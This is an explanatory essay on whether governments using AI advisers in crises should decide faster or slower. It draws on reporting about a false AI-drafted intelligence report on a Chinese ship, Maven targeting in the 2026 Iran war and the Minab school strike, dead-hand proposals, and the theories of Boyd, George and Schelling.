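# Speed and deliberation in crisis decisions when governments use AI advisers

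## What an AI adviser does in a crisis, and how much time leaders have

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system that gives political leaders or their staff assessments, forecasts or recommended options, while people still make the decisions. Governments, most visibly that of the United States, have begun to use such systems in the analysis that precedes decisions on war and peace. Their use is most delicate in a crisis, a confrontation between states in which leaders see a serious risk of war and have limited time to respond. Software that sorts thousands of reports in a minute may give leaders more time. It may also show them a mistaken report before anyone has checked it, or speed up events so much that nobody stops to talk to the other side. Strategists therefore disagree about whether leaders should accept slower, more cautious procedures to lower the risk of a war that nobody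 intended.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a scenario in which China has blockaded Taiwan and the US president is meeting with her National Security Council, including the secretaries of state and defense. An AI system takes part in the meeting virtually, and it can propose military courses of action and set out their likely consequences. Suppose it ranks a naval escort for merchant ships first. The president can order the escort tonight, or she can wait until morning while her staff find out which reports the ranking is based on and someone argues against it. By then the blockade may be more firmly established, and Beijing may have taken American silence for consent. But if the ranking is based on a false report, an order given tonight could bring American and Chinese warships within range of each other for no good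 reason.

### Two routes into a decision to use force

Much of the writing on military AI concerns weapons and targeting. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) examines the earlier decision of whether to fight at all, and describes two ways AI can enter it. The first is automated self-defence, in which a state lets a machine both choose a response and carry it out. For example, uncrewed submarines from two navies might meet and start fighting without orders from either government, or a program might answer a cyberattack without waiting for approval. The second is decision support, in which the system supplies predictions or recommendations and people still decide whether and when to use force.

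AI advisers are a form of decision support, in which leaders can choose between a quick and a slow procedure. When a government automates its defences, officials deliberate beforehand, as they write the rules. Automated systems matter to leaders in a crisis mainly because they can start an incident that someone must then handle at short notice.

Governments firmly favor keeping decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. American planning guidance calls for a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that such decisions should stay under human control. Erskine and Miller consider this sensible but insufficient. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, but might do so based on software's conclusions that neither he nor his staff can audit. The distinction between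 software that advises and software that decides is clear in principle, but would be much less clear to a leader with five minutes to approve a recommendation.

### From a ship's manifest to a president's desk

How much time an AI adviser saves depends on the level of analysis at which it works. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) sort the possible tasks by who would otherwise do them. Junior staff do tasks such as finding enemy vehicles in an image. Trained analysts look for patterns in an opponent's movements or communications. Senior analysts use a broad range of material to offer probable scenarios, perhaps with a recommended course of action. AI can take part at each level, and an error at the lowest level affects the work at the levels above it.

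One such error can be traced in a case from the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retraces the events from CNN's account.

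The chain began with collection. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, held the underlying intelligence, and an analyst combined classified signals intelligence with open sources that included details of the ship's manifest. AI can help at this stage by picking out the one odd manifest among thousands, which saves people many hours of reading. But someone has to confirm each item it flags, and a sensitive filter can easily flag more than a small staff can handle.

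The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, then had a chatbot summarize the material, and the output wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which was sent out. AI had sped up the slow work of interpretation and drafting, but officials took a closer look and found the mistake only when service members were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or an internal government system, which is important for understanding what went wrong.

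The public account follows the report only within the military. If it had gone to the White House, the president's staff would have wanted a forecast of how Beijing would respond if Americans boarded the ship. An AI system can produce such a forecast in seconds, and developers have worked on tools like this for some time. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, tested systems meant to anticipate an adversary's attacks. It is harder to know when to believe the forecast. Müller and his co-authors compare AI advice with cryptography. If a cipher fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it, which can reveal the failure. But if a government goes to war because of a forecast, nobody can observe what the opponent would have done otherwise. A quick forecast may therefore need more human judgment than a fact that takes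 longer to obtain, because nobody can look up whether the forecast is right.

After the forecast, the system suggests options, such as having the navy board the ship, shadow it, or wait while diplomats put the question to Beijing. A system that lists ten options helps tired officials who would have thought of only three, but lawyers, diplomats and commanders then have to examine the extra seven. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, many of them protective of their independence, and Erskine and Miller think different agencies will probably develop and use their own systems. A president could then face several AI assessments that disagree, and someone would have to reconcile them before the meeting could continue.

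The last step is the recommendation, which ranks one option first. This appears to save staff the work of comparing the options. But a responsible official will want to know why that option ranked first, and the experts whom Chivvis and Kavanagh gathered to play through the Taiwan crisis asked the same question before they would rely on their hypothetical assistant. If the system cannot give reasons that people can check, the staff must either redo the comparison or take the ranking on trust. Checking can therefore use up the hours that the government gained in earlier steps. Whether the government has time to check depends on the kind of crisis.

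### Minutes, hours and weeks

Decision time is the time between learning of an event and the last moment when a response is still useful. It varies by a factor of several thousand, though people who argue about AI and crises often speak as if it were always the same. A procedure that suits one crisis may therefore be reckless or impossible in another.

After a missile warning, a leader has only minutes to decide how to respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes far less. Early warning, which covers the sensors, software and staff that detect and report a possible missile attack, uses up part of that time before a leader hears anything. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.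 The figure is his own description rather than a measurement, but it gives the scale. In six minutes a leader can hear one briefing and ask perhaps two questions, but there is no time for a committee to compare options. AI might help by distinguishing a real attack from a sensor fault a little sooner.

A military incident usually leaves leaders hours to decide. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. About a day later President Trump called off retaliatory strikes. He wrote on Twitter the next morning that he had stopped them ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him to expect 150 deaths. The case of the Chinese ship belongs in the same class, and in both cases a short check, made very late, changed the outcome. A few hours is not enough time for a full policy review, but leaders can still consult a second analyst, call the people who collected the intelligence,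 and send a message to the other government.

Political crises last days or weeks. John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and Nikita Khrushchev announced their withdrawal on 28 October. The blockade of Taiwan in the Carnegie scenario would probably also last days or weeks. A crisis of this length allows for a deliberate process, meaning a procedure that sets aside time to check information, hear dissent and compare options before anyone acts.

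A crisis that lasts for days can include decisions that must be made much faster. On 27 October 1962, near the end of the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba, and Kennedy had to respond within hours. A leader who has planned for two weeks of deliberation may have to make the most important decision by the evening. The opposite mistake, probably more common in argument, is to treat the six minutes of a missile warning as a reason for haste in a blockade. The governments involved in a blockade largely set the deadline themselves and can move it, but they can't change a missile's flight time.

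### What escalation means, and where AI comes into it

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship and China had responded by seizing an American one, that would have been escalation. Strategists call escalation inadvertent when it results from a deliberate act whose effect nobody foresaw. If the boarding had led to a war with China over a cargo that did not exist, the escalation would have been inadvertent, because the Americans would have boarded the ship deliberately without foreseeing a war.

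Two further terms from nuclear strategy explain why some leaders can wait. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The usual example is missile submarines that an enemy cannot find, since they would survive an attack that destroyed the cities and silos at home. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when both expect war. Two rivals with such submarines come close to it. If their entire arsenals stood at known airfields instead, they would lose that stability because whichever attacked first might destroy the other's weapons on the ground, and each would know that the other had worked this out. A leader with a secure second-strike capability can let the six minutes pass and still be able to respond.

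AI can weaken a leader's assurance that her forces would survive an attack, even when it isn't advising anyone. Erskine and Miller note that persistent surveillance could expose mobile launchers and that better ocean sensing could make submarines easier to find. They do not expect AI to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future, but they are concerned about the doubt it could create. A leader who is unsure whether her forces would survive has a reason to use them early, and would feel more time pressure than the facts warrant.

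Among the ways in which AI advisers themselves could bring on escalation, three are worth keeping apart, because they call for different remedies.

One problem is wrong or aggressive advice. The system may report something false, as with the ship's cargo, or recommend force when a sensible official would be patient. More time alone does not correct such advice, but better systems would help, as would testing them before a crisis.

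Another problem is over-trust. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Erskine and Miller think fluent chatbots make it worse because readers assume that well-written sentences come from reasoning and a search for truth. A system that is nearly always right may be more dangerous than one that makes a mistake every week, because people stop watching for errors. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns of a more awkward form of the problem, in which a leader gets his own assumptions back "with the authority of objective analysis". He would then become more confident in them without good reason. Having more time reduces over-trust only if people use it to question what the AI tells them.

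Speed is a separate danger because it can do harm even when the advice is sound and the reader is careful. In a crisis, governments communicate partly by what they refrain from doing. A pause may be an offer, and a warning shot is meant only as a warning. The other side needs time to notice such a signal, argue about it and reply. Erskine and Miller observe that deterrence has rested on the assumption of human deliberation, fears and forbearance on both sides, and that faster decision cycles undermine it. If staff in each capital can recommend a response to a new development within minutes, the second response may be under way before the first has been understood. A slower procedure addresses this danger more directly than the others.

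Real cases mix all three. In the Chinese ship episode, the output was wrong and the checking came late. Intelligence officials also told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share reports faster. This evidence comes from anonymous sources and concerns a single near miss, so it cannot show how often such incidents happen, though one source said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community.

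### What the public knows about leaders' own use

In their 2024 introduction to an earlier collection of articles, *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller described AI's effect on decisions to start wars as limited and indirect. In January 2026 they still called its growing role in such decisions speculative, though they thought it imminent. Reports published later that year suggest that one leader had already tried using AI in this way.

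The best-known account concerns Donald Trump and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Știrile ProTV's *Trump l-a întrebat pe Grok ce s-ar întâmpla dacă SUA l-ar captura*, a Romanian summary of reporting by TIME, describes a private meeting with Musk in the White House in December 2025, where Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to a person who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and some Venezuelans did celebrate. The same source recalled that Trump was impressed.

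This is a forecast in the sense described above, and as far as anyone has reported, it reached a head of government without any staff analysis. The episode is far from proof that a chatbot started a military operation. TIME does not report that Grok recommended the capture. Daily Pakistan's *Did Trump really Ask Grok about ex-Venezuelan President Maduro before His Capture?* adds that the operation had reportedly been in preparation for much longer, and that no public evidence shows that the reply persuaded Trump to authorise it. The story also relies heavily on one unnamed witness. The celebrations are weak evidence of the quality of the advice, because Maduro's unpopularity was well known and the popular reaction was only one of the things a president would need to know.

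Use by the armed forces is better documented. Mail.ru's *Пентагон хочет внедрить нейросети в секретные военные системы*, relaying a February 2026 Reuters report, says the Pentagon wants to run commercial AI models on both classified and unclassified networks, for mission planning among other purposes. By then OpenAI had opened its tools to three million defence staff on an unclassified network. The Pentagon's head of AI said in June that the department had used Grok during the war with Iran to help deploy forces and select targets. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the Venezuelan operation, but its exact role remains unclear, as Dnes.bg's *Тръмп поискал съвет от Grok как да отвлече Мадуро?* notes. Claude may have summarised intelligence, interpreted satellite images or helped with decisions as events unfolded, and these roles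 differ greatly as evidence about AI advice. Officials and analysts told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs such uses across the military and the intelligence agencies.

Little is publicly known about whether or how AI output gets from analysts to the president. The reports on Grok and on the Chinese ship do not show whether National Security Council staff give the president AI-generated forecasts or options in a crisis, whether they label them as AI-generated, or who checks them. Nearly all of the reporting concerns the United States, and it does not describe in comparable detail what advice Chinese or Russian leaders receive from such systems.

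Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to Trump in late October to ask for a closed briefing by 11 November on his use of chatbots, including the vendors' contracts, the safeguards and the record-keeping. They argued that the Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers what the president and his staff type into a chatbot and what they get back. The National Archives advises federal agencies to keep AI results that officials rely on in making decisions, but lets each agency judge when officials have relied on them. Without such records, investigators could hardly tell whether an AI forecast had changed a leader's mind.

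The White House now has fewer staff to do the checking in a crisis. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, which relays a CNN investigation, reports that Trump has cut the National Security Council's staff from about 200 to less than half that. Former officials blamed the cuts for poor coordination and missed warnings during the war with Iran, though two of them acknowledged that a smaller council lets leaders bypass bureaucracy and act more quickly.

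## The case for deciding faster

The former officials who conceded that a smaller National Security Council can act more quickly were repeating an old military argument. American planners call the goal decision advantage, which means understanding a situation and deciding what to do sooner or better than an opponent. The idea owes most to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot in the Korean War who spent much of his later life studying why one side in a fight often collapses before it runs out of weapons.

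Boyd described fighting as a cycle of four steps. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself (works out what he is seeing, given his training and expectations), decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. By then the situation has changed, so he starts again, and his opponent is doing the same. Suppose one side needs two hours for a full cycle and the other needs six. When the slower side acts, its information is six hours old, and the faster side has moved twice and is about to move again. The slower side's order may be sensible but suited to a situation that no longer exists. Its staff then have to find out why the order failed, which puts them further behind.

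Boyd thought orientation was the most important step, since a side that misreads events merely makes its mistakes sooner. Popular versions of his argument leave this out and reduce it to "be quick". Advocates of AI have a good answer to the risk of misreading events. If machines gather the data, staff can think for longer and still finish before the other side does. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme. Cukor said that before this software, his people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it.

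The same reasoning can apply to the president facing a blockade of Taiwan, since a convoy that could have sailed on Monday may have to fight its way through on Thursday. Advocates of speed would say that waiting is also a decision, and that the opponent can use the delay.

### What governments have said about speed

American officials have claimed for some years that AI makes decisions both faster and better. On 2 November 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said AI could speed up commanders' decisions and improve their quality and accuracy, which "can be decisive in deterring a fight and winning in a fight" (Department of Defense, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*, 2023). The strategy she was presenting listed five outcomes under decision advantage, including better awareness of the battlefield and faster "kill chains", the military term for the steps from finding a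 target to striking it. Hicks was talking about commanders' decisions and did not say that a president should decide sooner whether to fight.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), under the heading "Speed Wins", that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was referring to how quickly the department adopts AI, not how quickly it goes to war. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory rule that slows this down. He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

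His policy still matters to leaders in a crisis. One of its seven lead projects develops AI agents for decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the push for speed covers advice as well as office work. Thirty days is also little time to learn where a new model tends to go wrong. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, summing up the general attitude: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". In April the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* promised decision advantage over "near-peer adversaries", which in American usage chiefly means China and Russia.

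Other governments have made related claims. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Britain announced in 2025 that it would build a Digital Targeting Web, linking sensors to weapons so that its forces could make and carry out battlefield decisions faster. But *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that as AI tools become routine they risk "trading out human consideration for a need of speed".

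All these statements concern armed forces and what they buy. They do not by themselves show that heads of government should also decide faster, but nuclear strategists have argued that these leaders should.

### An automated answer to a six-minute warning

Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), an article in War on the Rocks, starts from “attack-time compression”, the shrinking time available to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin argue that Russia and China are now developing hypersonic cruise missiles that might strike six minutes after launch, gliders that can disguise their target until the last few seconds, and low-flying cruise missiles that radar may miss. Americans must still detect the attack, decide what to do and transmit the order, and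 faster missiles do not shorten those steps. At some point there is not enough time to complete them. An enemy who noticed this might conclude that a surprise attack would go unanswered, and deterrence would then fail.

Lowther and McGiffin see four ways out:

- The United States could strengthen its second-strike capability, for instance by moving land-based missiles around on roads and railways.
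- It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming.
- It could place its own missiles close to its adversaries, so that they too have little warning and a reason to negotiate.
- It could build a command system that uses AI. The president would approve responses in advance, and the software would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order one.

The "dead hand" in the title is a nickname for Perimeter, a Soviet system that leaders could activate if they feared they were about to lose control, and that could then launch the country's remaining missiles. The American system would go further, because it would assess the incoming attack itself.

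A defender of this plan could say that it improves deliberation by moving it to peacetime, when the president could take as many weeks as she liked to consider her options with lawyers and generals, instead of six minutes at night. Lowther and McGiffin were also more tentative than their reputation suggests. They wrote that the country "may need" such a system, conceded that AI's failures are numerous, and said that the choice among the options was not their main concern. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nonetheless summarised their solution as giving AI control over the launch button.

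O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answered Lowther and McGiffin on the same website a month later. He pointed out that over a long route a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. He added that cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast have threatened Washington for decades, and that some American missile submarines are always at sea, where they would survive an attack on the capital. Reagan's memoir supports O'Brien's point that short warning is not new. Lowther and McGiffin allow a president at most six minutes to decide, the same figure Reagan had complained of a generation earlier. Their evidence about stealthy missiles is better, but it counts against their remedy, since software cannot respond to a missile that the sensors have missed.

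O'Brien's other objection, which seems to me harder to answer, concerns the reliability of the machine's information. Before a crisis, an adversary has good reason to feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but O'Brien replied that in Go the positions of the stones are never in doubt. The early-warning systems of both superpowers have reported attacks that were not happening. A president can decide in peacetime how to respond to a hundred incoming missiles, but the plan would also leave software to judge whether the missiles are really coming, which nobody can settle in advance.

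O'Brien preferred cheaper ways of keeping a president in command, such as mobile command posts, sealed instructions for submarine captains, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. These resemble the first of Lowther and McGiffin's own options.

O'Brien accepted the value of speed in some cases. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American military leaders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing about this evidence that nuclear warheads were already there. Software that connected the photographs in time would have helped Kennedy a great deal. O'Brien therefore wanted AI as an aid to decisions, and American policy on nuclear use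 has stayed close to that position.

### Hours into minutes in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an example of AI speeding up military planning. According to Defense One (2026), before an air campaign a specialist matches each target with a munition, a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike may be, planners turn the list of targets into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, shortens several of these steps. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit them. According to CSIS, an army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000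 from the 2003 Iraq war.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to a White House count reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name the tools, though press reports identify them as Maven and Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that the pairing was "turning weeks-long battle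 planning into real-time operations".

By the second week, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Boyd's theory would predict such a decline when an opponent loses launchers faster than he can move them. But the figures come from one of the combatants, and they do not separate the software's contribution from that of the heavy bombing.

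On the first day of the war, American missiles also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school had its own website. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

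Accounts of what caused the Minab school strike have become more complicated. In March, former officials blamed people and stale data rather than AI, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Pentagon investigators found that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to a September Bloomberg report cited in the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds, from the same investigation, that much of the work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had reviewed the site.

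Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and this has reportedly found some anomalies. The public still relies on anonymous officials for all of this. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Nothing published so far shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

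Defense One concluded that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. An advocate of speed could accept this and still oppose a slower campaign, because Palantir's new function is meant to make checking as fast as targeting. The function came several months too late for Minab, where a person with a recent satellite photograph could have seen the playground.

### When people become the bottleneck

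The usual remedy for such errors is to give a person the final decision. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that in a fast war this can make the result worse. Their essay for the college's online journal *War Room* is called *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, after a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The women end up hiding chocolates in their mouths and hats, and the supervisor, who sees no unwrapped ones, orders the belt to go faster.

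Hill and Gerras expect officers to behave in much the same way. Sensors and drones produce more decisions than people can make in time. While decisions wait, the facts behind them go out of date, and later steps that depend on them suffer too. Officers then approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without reading them properly, or change the system's settings so that fewer questions reach them, though on paper a human is still in control. One Israeli user of Lavender, a program that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". Hill and Gerras reluctantly conclude that machines with authority to kill without human approval are probably inevitable. They add that a machine designed to weigh the risk to people might choose more humanely than an officer using one built only to advise.

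The reports from Minab fit their account of how people behave, because staff there seem to have trusted the system to do their checking. The reports give less support to removing the people. A fully automated system using the same database would have had the same false entry for the school, and nobody could have questioned it.

The argument also depends on people having to make many decisions with no control over the timing. These conditions are common on a battlefield but rare in a cabinet room. A crew defending a ship against a swarm of drones faces both, while a president considering war has only a handful of decisions to make and can often choose when to make them.

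Bundled approvals, however, do reach the president. When she orders an opening assault, her single approval may cover a thousand targets, many of them selected with the help of software, and she has no time to examine any of them. She may have thought about the war for a month, but that will not help if her staff had only minutes to review the target list.

### From the battlefield to the cabinet room

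Critics of the case for speed mostly accept that fast targeting has military value, but they deny that it obliges anyone to decide quickly whether to fight. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that targeting systems are designed to generate as many valuable targets as possible. They are not designed to assess whether hitting more targets sooner will win the war. Leaders, he said, have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. This does not prove that haste was the mistake, since a slower campaign might have gone no better. But the speed of the strikes did not settle how the war would end, and a president needs to think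 about that before starting one.

The sequence of events in Washington also supports the critics, because the president set the military's pace. Trump gave the order to begin, and his administration demanded an overwhelming first strike. According to the investigators' reported account, that demand reduced the time for checking targets. Nothing about Maven required Trump to act in February rather than March. If staff can prepare strikes in minutes, a president can in principle wait longer before ordering them.

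Supporters of speed can reply that Iran's government had little time to deliberate in the same war. Within a day, American and Israeli forces had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A government under such an attack cannot wait until morning to decide, because by then it may have lost its radars, its launchers and some of its ministers. An American ally might one day face an equally fast opponent, and its leaders would have just as little time.

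This is true of the first hours of an attack, but it does not follow that governments should decide faster. Quicker deliberation would have done little for Khamenei once the bombs were falling. Iran still launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war, by Cooper's count, even though its leader had died on the first day. Iranian commanders presumably had orders or authority to act before the war began. If so, preparation gave Iran the ability to retaliate that advocates hope to get from speed, much as missile submarines do for a nuclear power. Such preparation carries its own risk, since officers authorized in advance to fire may do so when their government would have held back.

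Faster military planning can also put a subtler pressure on leaders to decide quickly. When planning a campaign took weeks, diplomats had time to work and presidents had time for second thoughts, although nobody had designed the process for that purpose. If the plan is ready the same afternoon, that pause disappears unless the leader insists on one. She can still wait, but she has lost her easiest excuse for waiting and will have to explain the delay to generals who are ready to go.

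Boyd's theory is also about how to beat an opponent. A fighter pilot gains when his opponent is too confused to respond, and a president may want to confuse an enemy in the same way once a war has begun. In the crisis before a war, however, she usually needs an opponent who can still understand her signals and back down.

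## The case for slowing down

An opponent cannot back down before working out what has happened, what the other side wants and whether to accept it. Two American scholars made the classic case for slowing down decades before any government had software that could rank a president's options. Alexander George, a political scientist, focused mainly on what two governments can tell each other while one is using force. Thomas Schelling, an economist, asked what each government fears will happen if it waits.

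### Leaving the opponent time to answer

George, Hall and Simons (1971), in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, compared three American attempts to change an opponent's behaviour with threats and limited force, in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. George's opening chapter distinguishes between what armed forces can destroy and what a president can use. An air force may have hundreds of bombers ready and still lack a plan that the president would order in a crisis, because every plan is too big or has no stopping point. From accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, George drew seven requirements for military action in a crisis:

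1. The president authorises each military step and follows events closely enough to change the plan.
2. Military action includes pauses in which the opponent can assess what has happened, consider any proposal and reply.
3. Every step shows resolve and fits the president's demand, so that the opponent does not suspect larger or smaller aims.
4. Military moves support the diplomacy under way.
5. The president can expect the action to work and to do little damage to anything else.
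6. The action does not leave the opponent with an urgent need to escalate.
7. It does not look like the start of a large war.

The second requirement is that a president who wants compliance must leave gaps between blows. A threat succeeds when the opponent decides that complying is better than fighting. To decide this, he has to learn what has happened, understand the demand and settle the matter with his own generals and ministers. All of that takes time, and a new blow every hour makes him start again. Schelling adds in "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that the opponent must also believe the pain will stop if he complies. A government under continuous bombardment has little reason to believe that.

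This argument would hold even if everyone's information were perfect. If the AI adviser's report on the Taiwan blockade were right in every detail, the president would still need to pause, because the Chinese leadership needs time to deliberate and faster analysis in Washington does not speed up deliberations in Beijing. Time also helps with accuracy, since a president who moves in steps can look at the results of one before ordering the next. Advocates of speed who promise better information have answered only the point about accuracy.

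George's main example of a government ignoring these requirements is the United States in Korea. In late October and early November 1950, Chinese troops fought several sharp engagements with South Korean and American forces in North Korea, then broke off contact. On 9 November the National Security Council recommended seeking a negotiated settlement. For weeks there was hardly any fighting against the Chinese. George thought it possible that Beijing had stopped on purpose, to give Washington time to absorb the message that China had intervened and would fight. But General Douglas MacArthur and officials in Washington came to suspect that the Chinese were having second thoughts. MacArthur resumed his march towards the Chinese border, and on 25 November the Chinese launched an all-out offensive.

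George did not claim to know why the Chinese withdrew. Withdrawing after a fight was also standard in their guerrilla doctrine. Whatever the reason, Washington had the time that it needed according to the theory, and wasted it by letting a general pursue one policy while diplomats began another. The episode is better evidence for the fourth requirement than for the second. It also shows that any plan that relies on pauses can fail if the other side doesn't recognise them.

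George conceded that his requirements are hard to meet. Presidents run out of small, separate steps in a long crisis, and officers trained to keep up momentum dislike stopping. He had few cases to work from, and he and his co-authors warned readers against generalising from Kennedy's success in Cuba. Still, the requirements suggest that staff should ask how any AI adviser scores a pause. A system that ranks options by their military effect will probably score a pause as a disadvantage, unless someone has set it to count the opponent's time to reply as a benefit.

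### Schelling and the premium on haste

In 1960 the public worried that a seagull or a meteor on a radar screen might start a nuclear war. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, replied that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A seagull on radar is dangerous only if someone mistakes it for a missile and acts. Schelling argued that a sane leader could act on such poor evidence if they believed that striking second would be far worse than striking first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* applies a similar thought about accidents and decisions to current software.

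A small calculation, simplified from his essay, shows how this works. Let A be what a leader expects to lose in a war that he starts, and B the larger amount he expects to lose in a war that his enemy starts. Let p be the probability that the enemy is about to attack. If he strikes, he loses A for certain. If he waits, he loses pB on average, counting peace as no loss. On this reckoning he does better to strike whenever

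p > A/B

If all his bombers stand on a few airfields, B might be ten times A, and he will strike once he thinks the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. If most of his weapons are in submarines that would survive whether or not he strikes first, B is barely larger than A, and he will strike only if he is almost certain of an attack. The larger the gap between A and B, the stronger his incentive to act quickly.

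The enemy is making the same calculation. His estimate of p depends on how nervous he thinks the first leader is, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid, even if neither wants a war. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that the worst confrontation is one in which each side thinks it will win by moving first and lose by being slow (long extracts appear in Isegoria's 2026 blog post, *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it*). His example was 1914, when European armies depended on railway timetables that could hardly be interrupted once troops were moving, and getting ready for war took the same steps as starting one. Military technology that "puts a premium on haste in a crisis", a phrase Athenarium quotes from the book, makes war itself more tempting.

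If neither side gains much by going first, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait". Waiting improves accuracy because it gives a leader time to find out whether the alarm was real. It also has a less obvious value in bargaining. An enemy who knows that the leader can safely wait has less reason to fear a hasty attack, so he can wait too. The leader can also use the time to change what the enemy believes. Schelling suggested telling the enemy that an accident had happened and asking him to wait until the situation was clear.

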